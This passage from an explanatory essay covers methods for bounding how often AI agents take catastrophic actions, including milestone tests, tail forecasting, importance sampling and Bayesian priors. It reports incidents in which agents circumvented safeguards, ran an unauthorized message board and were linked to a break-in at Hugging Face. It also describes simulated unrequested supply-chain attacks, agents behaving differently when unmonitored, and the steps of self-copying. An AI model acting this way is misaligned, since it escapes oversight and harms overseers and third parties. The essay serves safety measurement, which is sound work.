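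OpenAI's coding record has an advantage here because it comes from real work. The company reported in March that it had found no real-world cases of sabotage or scheming in this traffic. The record could still be misleading if agents knew about the monitoring and behaved differently without it. It contains no evidence on whether they did, because nobody checked the sessions that the monitor didn't cover.

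### Continuing to count after release

Developers can address many of these problems by continuing to count agent-hours after release. Those hours come from the current model, working on customers' real tasks with the safeguards actually in use, and there is no test for the agent to recognize. OpenAI similarly wrote in July that evaluation conditions will never perfectly match real use. It therefore recommends combining tests with a limited, monitored release that can be paused or reversed.

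The customer with 10,000 agents could switch them all to a new model, discard the old hours, and still establish a new bound quickly because the fleet is large.

| Time since the switch | Clean agent-hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 | one per 3,300 agent-hours |
| 1 day | 240,000 | one per 80,000 |
| 1 week | 1.68 million | one per 560,000 |
| 7 weeks | 11.8 million | one per 3.9 million |

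The customer knows least about the new model in the first hours, when the whole fleet is already using it. Starting with a hundred agents would be safer, although each row of the table would then take a hundred times as long to reach. A gradual release does not change how many agent-hours it takes to reveal a given danger. It limits the harm that occurs between the first event and the moment when someone stops the agents. The expected number of further events in that time is:

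rate × number of agents × delay

At one catastrophic action per 100,000 agent-hours, a fleet of 10,000 agents would cause about 72 more catastrophic actions during a 30-day delay, and a fleet of 100 would cause 0.72. If people stopped all 10,000 agents within 30 minutes, the expected number would be 0.05. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the attack, and for the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

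OpenAI had been much slower before. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know the board existed. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on July 19, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be right, but the company had used its investigation's findings to make the monitoring better at recognizing these behaviors, so an unfamiliar kind of failure would be a harder test.

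Continued observation also works less well if developers only repair the failures they see. thezvi argues that this leaves the underlying tendency in place, so that a more capable model will find new ways around its limits. OpenAI repaired the sandbox and also trained the long-horizon model to remember its instructions, and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer sessions. thezvi doubts that forgetfulness was the real cause.

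OpenAI then reran a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. These reruns are useful evidence about known failures, but they don't show how well the safeguards would catch new ones. Because the model still attempted misaligned actions, any incident-free hours recorded after the repairs are evidence about the model and its safeguards in combination, and the count should restart if either changes.

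On July 20, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access to the long-horizon model. It did not say how many hours or sessions this covered, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound. On the same day, its investigators connected the agents in its unmonitored evaluations to the attack on Hugging Face.

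## Ways to learn more from fewer hours

Developers replace models so often that few agents will ever accumulate the millions of incident-free hours needed for a low bound. Several methods can reach a low bound with far fewer hours, but each relies on an assumption that an incident-free record cannot confirm. Analysts therefore need to know how wrong the bound would be if that assumption failed.

### Testing a catastrophe in stages

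Many catastrophes take several steps. To set up an unauthorized copy of itself, for example, an agent might have to obtain a password, rent a server, transfer its files and start the copy. An evaluator can test each step separately by starting the agent in a state where the earlier steps are already done and giving it a few tries at the next.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test proves. Its example is a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If a model passes each milestone with probability p, the chance that all forty tries fail is (1 − p)^40. At the paper's 97.5% confidence level, p is at most 8.8%, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or 0.006%.

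An agent in use gets more than four tries, and the risk then depends on what a failure costs it. Call the number of milestones k and the total number of attempts B, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. There are about B places where such a streak could begin, so the chance of completing the task is about:

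Bp^k

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only k successes in total, however many failures come between them. When successes are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean Bp, and the chance of at least k is about:

(Bp)^k/k!

Ten attempts contain seven possible streaks of four, but 210 possible sets of any four attempts. With p at 8.8%, an agent that keeps its progress has an exact chance of 0.8% of completing the task in ten attempts, and the chance passes 1% at the eleventh. The approximation gives 2.5% for ten attempts because it is accurate only when Bp is small, and here Bp is 0.88. If every failure resets the agent, the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. At this p, 169 attempts would produce about 15 successes on average, so an agent that kept its progress would almost certainly finish. At 95% confidence, the same calculations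 give limits of 12 attempts with progress kept and 371 with resets.

The saving is large in both cases. Showing directly that at most 1% of 169-attempt campaigns succeed would take 368 failed campaigns at the same confidence level, or about 62,000 attempts, whereas the milestone test took 40. For ten-attempt campaigns, the direct test would take 3,680 attempts. The gap between the two rules grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a target risk of 0.01%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that about 1,200 clean tries are enough if failures reset the agent, but about 16 million are needed if it keeps its progress.

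Agents in field experiments usually keep their progress. A stolen password still works after the agent fails to rent a server, and an agent with lasting memory can write down what it has tried. In AISI's July test, later agents reused accounts that earlier ones left behind. The limit of ten attempts is the one that applies to such agents.

Both limits assume that reaching a milestone is no harder from the prepared state than from any state the agent reaches by itself. An agent that finds the password on its own may also learn the network's layout, which a prepared state can leave out. The milestone tests cannot check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents complete the whole task. The calculation also requires that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the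 goal by another route.

A hidden factor that makes every milestone easy at once would also invalidate the calculation. Suppose the agent knows a trick that works on every milestone in 8.8% of campaigns, and fails every milestone in the rest. It then has an 8.8% chance of passing all four, about 1,500 times the 0.006% calculated earlier. If such dependence is possible, a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that the paper cites gives a bound of about 9%, which is no better than the bound from testing the whole task forty times.

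Evaluators can make the starting points more realistic by saving them from real runs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENT-RISK* to predict how a stricter safeguard would change the behavior of an agent working in a sandbox. The safeguard refused commands that a monitor rated as risky and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 earlier runs contained no refusals, so it could not show what the agent would do after one. Zhao and colleagues restored the agent at each point where the safeguard would have refused a command and let it continue from there. For two versions of the safeguard, the reruns led to the same decisions as live tests with about half the agent calls.

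This saving depends on how faithfully the evaluator restores the agent. If restored agents behave differently from live ones in at most 5% of cases, and 20% of runs need a rerun, the estimated chance of harm can be off by up to one percentage point. That error matters little for a frequent policy violation, but it is 10,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

### Extrapolating from milder events

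A team can also count mild misbehavior and estimate how often it turns into something worse:

rate of catastrophic actions = rate of mild events × share of mild events that become catastrophic

Suppose the laboratory's week without a catastrophic action contained 40 mild events, meaning unauthorized but harmless actions. That record alone gives an upper bound of 3/40 on the share of such events that become catastrophic. Multiplying this bound by the rate of 40 mild events per T agent-hours gives 3/T, the bound the laboratory already had. Counting mild events therefore reduces the hours needed only if the estimate of the share comes from another source.

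If an earlier deployment recorded 5,000 mild events, five of which became catastrophic, the laboratory's best estimate is one catastrophic action per 420,000 agent-hours. Splitting the 5% chance of error between the two counts gives an upper bound of one per 132,000, about 24 times lower than the original bound of one per 5,600. The hundred agents would have needed almost 24 weeks to reach the same bound from incident-free hours alone.

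The share has to be the same in both places, and the driving figures given earlier show how it can differ. Human drivers have about 18 crashes with an injury for every one with a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 180 injury crashes predicts ten serious ones, but Waymo had about three. The extrapolation would have overstated the danger about threefold, erring on the side of caution.

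For agents, the error could easily go the other way. Training that stops an agent from sending embarrassing emails would reduce the count of mild events, and the extrapolated rate of catastrophes would fall even if the true rate stayed the same. A catastrophe may also have a different cause from the mild events, or come from an agent that avoids minor offenses because they might draw attention. OpenAI's agents showed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, including an unauthorized message board in May, but one such sequence is not enough to estimate the ratio of mild events to catastrophes.

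### Forecasting from the most dangerous test cases

A model that gives a safe answer may have had a small chance of giving a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. An evaluator can estimate it by repeating the query many times. If the harmful answer is one specific sentence, the evaluator can also calculate the probability from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

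The evaluator measures this probability, p, for each query in a test set, takes the ten highest values and converts each to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The evaluator fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

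In a made-up example, the most dangerous of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Size of the exponent | Chance of the harmful answer for the most dangerous query |
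|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | one in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | one in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | one in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.2 | one in 15 |

A developer could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers to forecast the risk in a deployment a thousand times as large. Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

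They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. The average error for the worst prompt was five percentage points. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does with open-ended prompts. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

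Later tests have given mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used risk estimates for 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst of the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was nearly two orders of magnitude too low.

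They trace the errors to three sources. Fitting a line to a few points is noisy, the true curve may bend beyond the tested range, and a rare kind of input is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, about one prompt in 300 was an attack that another program had optimized. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model handles the rare kind, no method of fitting the line can correct the forecast.

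Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its highest scores do follow a line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a small simulated maze. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and suggest checking for this with measurements not used in training.

The maze is the closest either paper comes to an agent taking many steps, and it was simple enough that the risk could be calculated exactly. No such calculation exists for an agent that browses the web for ten hours. If an event had a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in each run of a ten-hour task, seeing it once would take 10,000 runs on average, or 100,000 agent-hours. The method would therefore not save agent-hours if it relied on repeated runs to estimate that chance.

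### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a more dangerous model and correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues change a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is one two-thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The original model's rate is then 0.01%. Five hundred samples from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

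In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to give every kind of harmful answer that the original might give. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length first.

Long runs are harder because the weight for a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If the two models differ by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. A handful of runs could then determine the whole estimate. A precise estimate for one wording of an input is also weak evidence about a deployment, because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability. One model had a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering a harmful question, but about a one-in-700 chance when Angell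 and colleagues reworded it.

*Subset simulation* divides a rare event into more common stages, as the milestone tests do. To estimate a probability of one in 100,000, an evaluator finds the danger score that a tenth of the samples exceed, then generates new samples above that score and finds the score that a tenth of those exceed. After five rounds, multiplying the five shares gives 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling at 10% precision.

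It is hard to find a score that rises steadily as a sample gets closer to failure. SCARCE derives one from the internal representations of a neural network. Wang and colleagues applied it to attempts to talk a chat model into breaking its rules, and their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the close match is weak evidence about the true error. The attacks also succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues got rare events only by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in 1,000.

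SCARCE also needs labeled examples of failures for calibration, and a clean record contains none. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error rose to about 42%. The method's statistical guarantee limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, but not how far it can fall below it, which is what a safety bound requires. Wang and colleagues say that open-ended deployment is outside the method's scope.

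Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use subset simulation without access to a model's internals. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were strings of word fragments chosen by a random process, so the estimated probabilities apply to prompts generated that way. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates for ordinary use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another estimator for individual rare events and suggests using its results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

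All these methods must produce at least some failures or near-failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating risk without any, by analyzing how the network computes its output. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large 1% of the time and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If they are always too large together, it is 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the quantities are related, which is the difficult part to work out.

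The approach might reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a danger that no amount of incident-free testing can rule out. But it is also the furthest from practical use. The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, and that it did not know how to build the catastrophe detector they require. Its examples involve a system that receives one project description and suggests one action.

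### Making the event more likely on purpose

Evaluators can also place an agent in a situation where the dangerous behavior is more likely. AISI did this in simulated tests that it reported in September 2026. In some runs, the agents carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters.

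At rates this high, a few dozen runs are enough to see the behavior, and nobody outside the simulation gets hurt. Converting the rates to ordinary use requires another number:

rate per ordinary task = share of tasks that create such a situation × chance of an attack in that situation

The simulated tests estimate only the second factor, so the published percentages can't establish how often Astra would carry out an attack during ordinary tasks. If one ordinary task in 1,000 put Astra in a comparable situation, and it behaved as it did in the simulation, it would carry out an attack in about one task in 3,400. If only one task in a million did so, the rate would be about one in 3.4 million.

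A team can estimate the missing share from its own logs, because the situation is harmless and may be fairly common. If none of the laboratory's 2,000 tasks created the situation, the upper bound on the share is one task in 670. Multiplying by 29.2% modestly lowers the bound on attacks, to one task in 2,300.

The gain is much larger for an agent that behaves well under pressure. If the laboratory's agent also completed 1,000 simulated runs without an attack, both factors would have low upper bounds. With the allowed chance of error split between the two bounds, their product is about one attack in 147,000 tasks, roughly 220 times lower than the bound from the 2,000 tasks alone. This product covers only attacks that begin in the simulated situation, so an agent that attacks for some other reason could have a much higher rate.

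The agent also has to behave in the simulation as it would in reality. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code about 25 times as often as in AISI's real test. The real test had only one such case, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 1,000. The real test was also a hacking challenge, so applying its result to office work would require another conversion factor.

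### Using confidence from before the run

A favorable prior can also shorten a test, but in the contrast-medium example nearly all the confidence came from the shape of the prior. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood and colleagues have worked on a more cautious method called *conservative Bayesian inference*, including for self-driving cars. The analyst states only one or two beliefs about the rate, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favorable answer.

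Suppose a customer wants 95% confidence that an agent's rate of catastrophic actions is at most one per million agent-hours. Before the test, engineering evidence gives the customer 90% confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 million. The least favorable prior puts that 90% probability at exactly one per 100 million. It puts the other 10% just above one per million, because agents that barely miss the target are more likely to pass the test than those with higher rates.

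The odds that the agent meets the target start at nine to one. After T clean agent-hours they are:

9 × exp((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸) × T)

The customer reaches 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to one, after about 755,000 clean agent-hours, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs. Its last column gives the chance that an agent with a rate of one incident per million agent-hours would pass the shortened test.

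| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 million | Clean agent-hours needed | Chance that an agent at one per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 5% |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 21% |
| 90% | 755,000 | 47% |
| 95% | none | 100% |

At 50%, the requirement is almost the same as under the rule of three, and a more doubtful customer needs more hours. In the bottom row, the customer already has the desired confidence and runs no test.

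If the prior is wrong, the test is too short to reveal it. Suppose the evidence before the test justified only 50% confidence that the agent meets the target, but the customer claimed 90%. After 755,000 clean agent-hours, the customer would report 95% confidence when the correct figure would be 68%.

A single catastrophic action could eliminate all confidence that the rate is below the target. The least favorable prior would then put the 90% at a rate of zero, which the event rules out, leaving only the 10% above the target. The analyst could keep some confidence only if they had stated beforehand how low the rate could plausibly be.

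It is also hard to justify 90% confidence in an agent. A developer's record with earlier models is little help, because confirming that even one of them stayed below one event per million agent-hours would take 3 million incident-free hours. Limits outside the model are a better basis for confidence. If a bank's software blocks every transfer above $100, engineers can test that software separately, and their confidence in it need not depend on what the agent tries to do.

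### What each method saves and assumes

The savings in this table come from the examples above, so they show what is possible under favorable conditions.

| Method | Saving | Assumption that pays for it | Closest test to a multi-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 40 tries instead of 62,000 attempts if failures reset progress, or instead of 3,680 if they do not | Prepared states are no harder than real ones, with no shortcuts or shared hidden cause | Agents started from prepared states |
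| Reruns from saved states | About half the agent calls | The restored agent behaves like the live one | An agent in a sandbox |
| Milder events | Bound 24 times lower | The share that become catastrophic is the same elsewhere | None; for cars, the ratio was off by a factor of three |
| Tail forecasts | 900 queries used to forecast 90,000 | The highest scores stay on a line, and no rare kind of input is missing | A small simulated maze |
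| Importance sampling | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | The altered model can fail in every way the original can | Single answers from chat models |
| Subset simulation | 100,000 samples instead of 10 million | The score tracks closeness to failure | Attacks on a chat model |
| Analysis of the network | Could work without observing any failures | The analysis captures how internal quantities are related | None |
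| Simulated pressure | Bound 220 times lower, if every simulated run is clean | The agent behaves the same in reality, and the danger has no other source | Simulated hacking tasks |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A quarter of the clean hours with 90% prior confidence | The prior confidence is justified | Self-driving cars |
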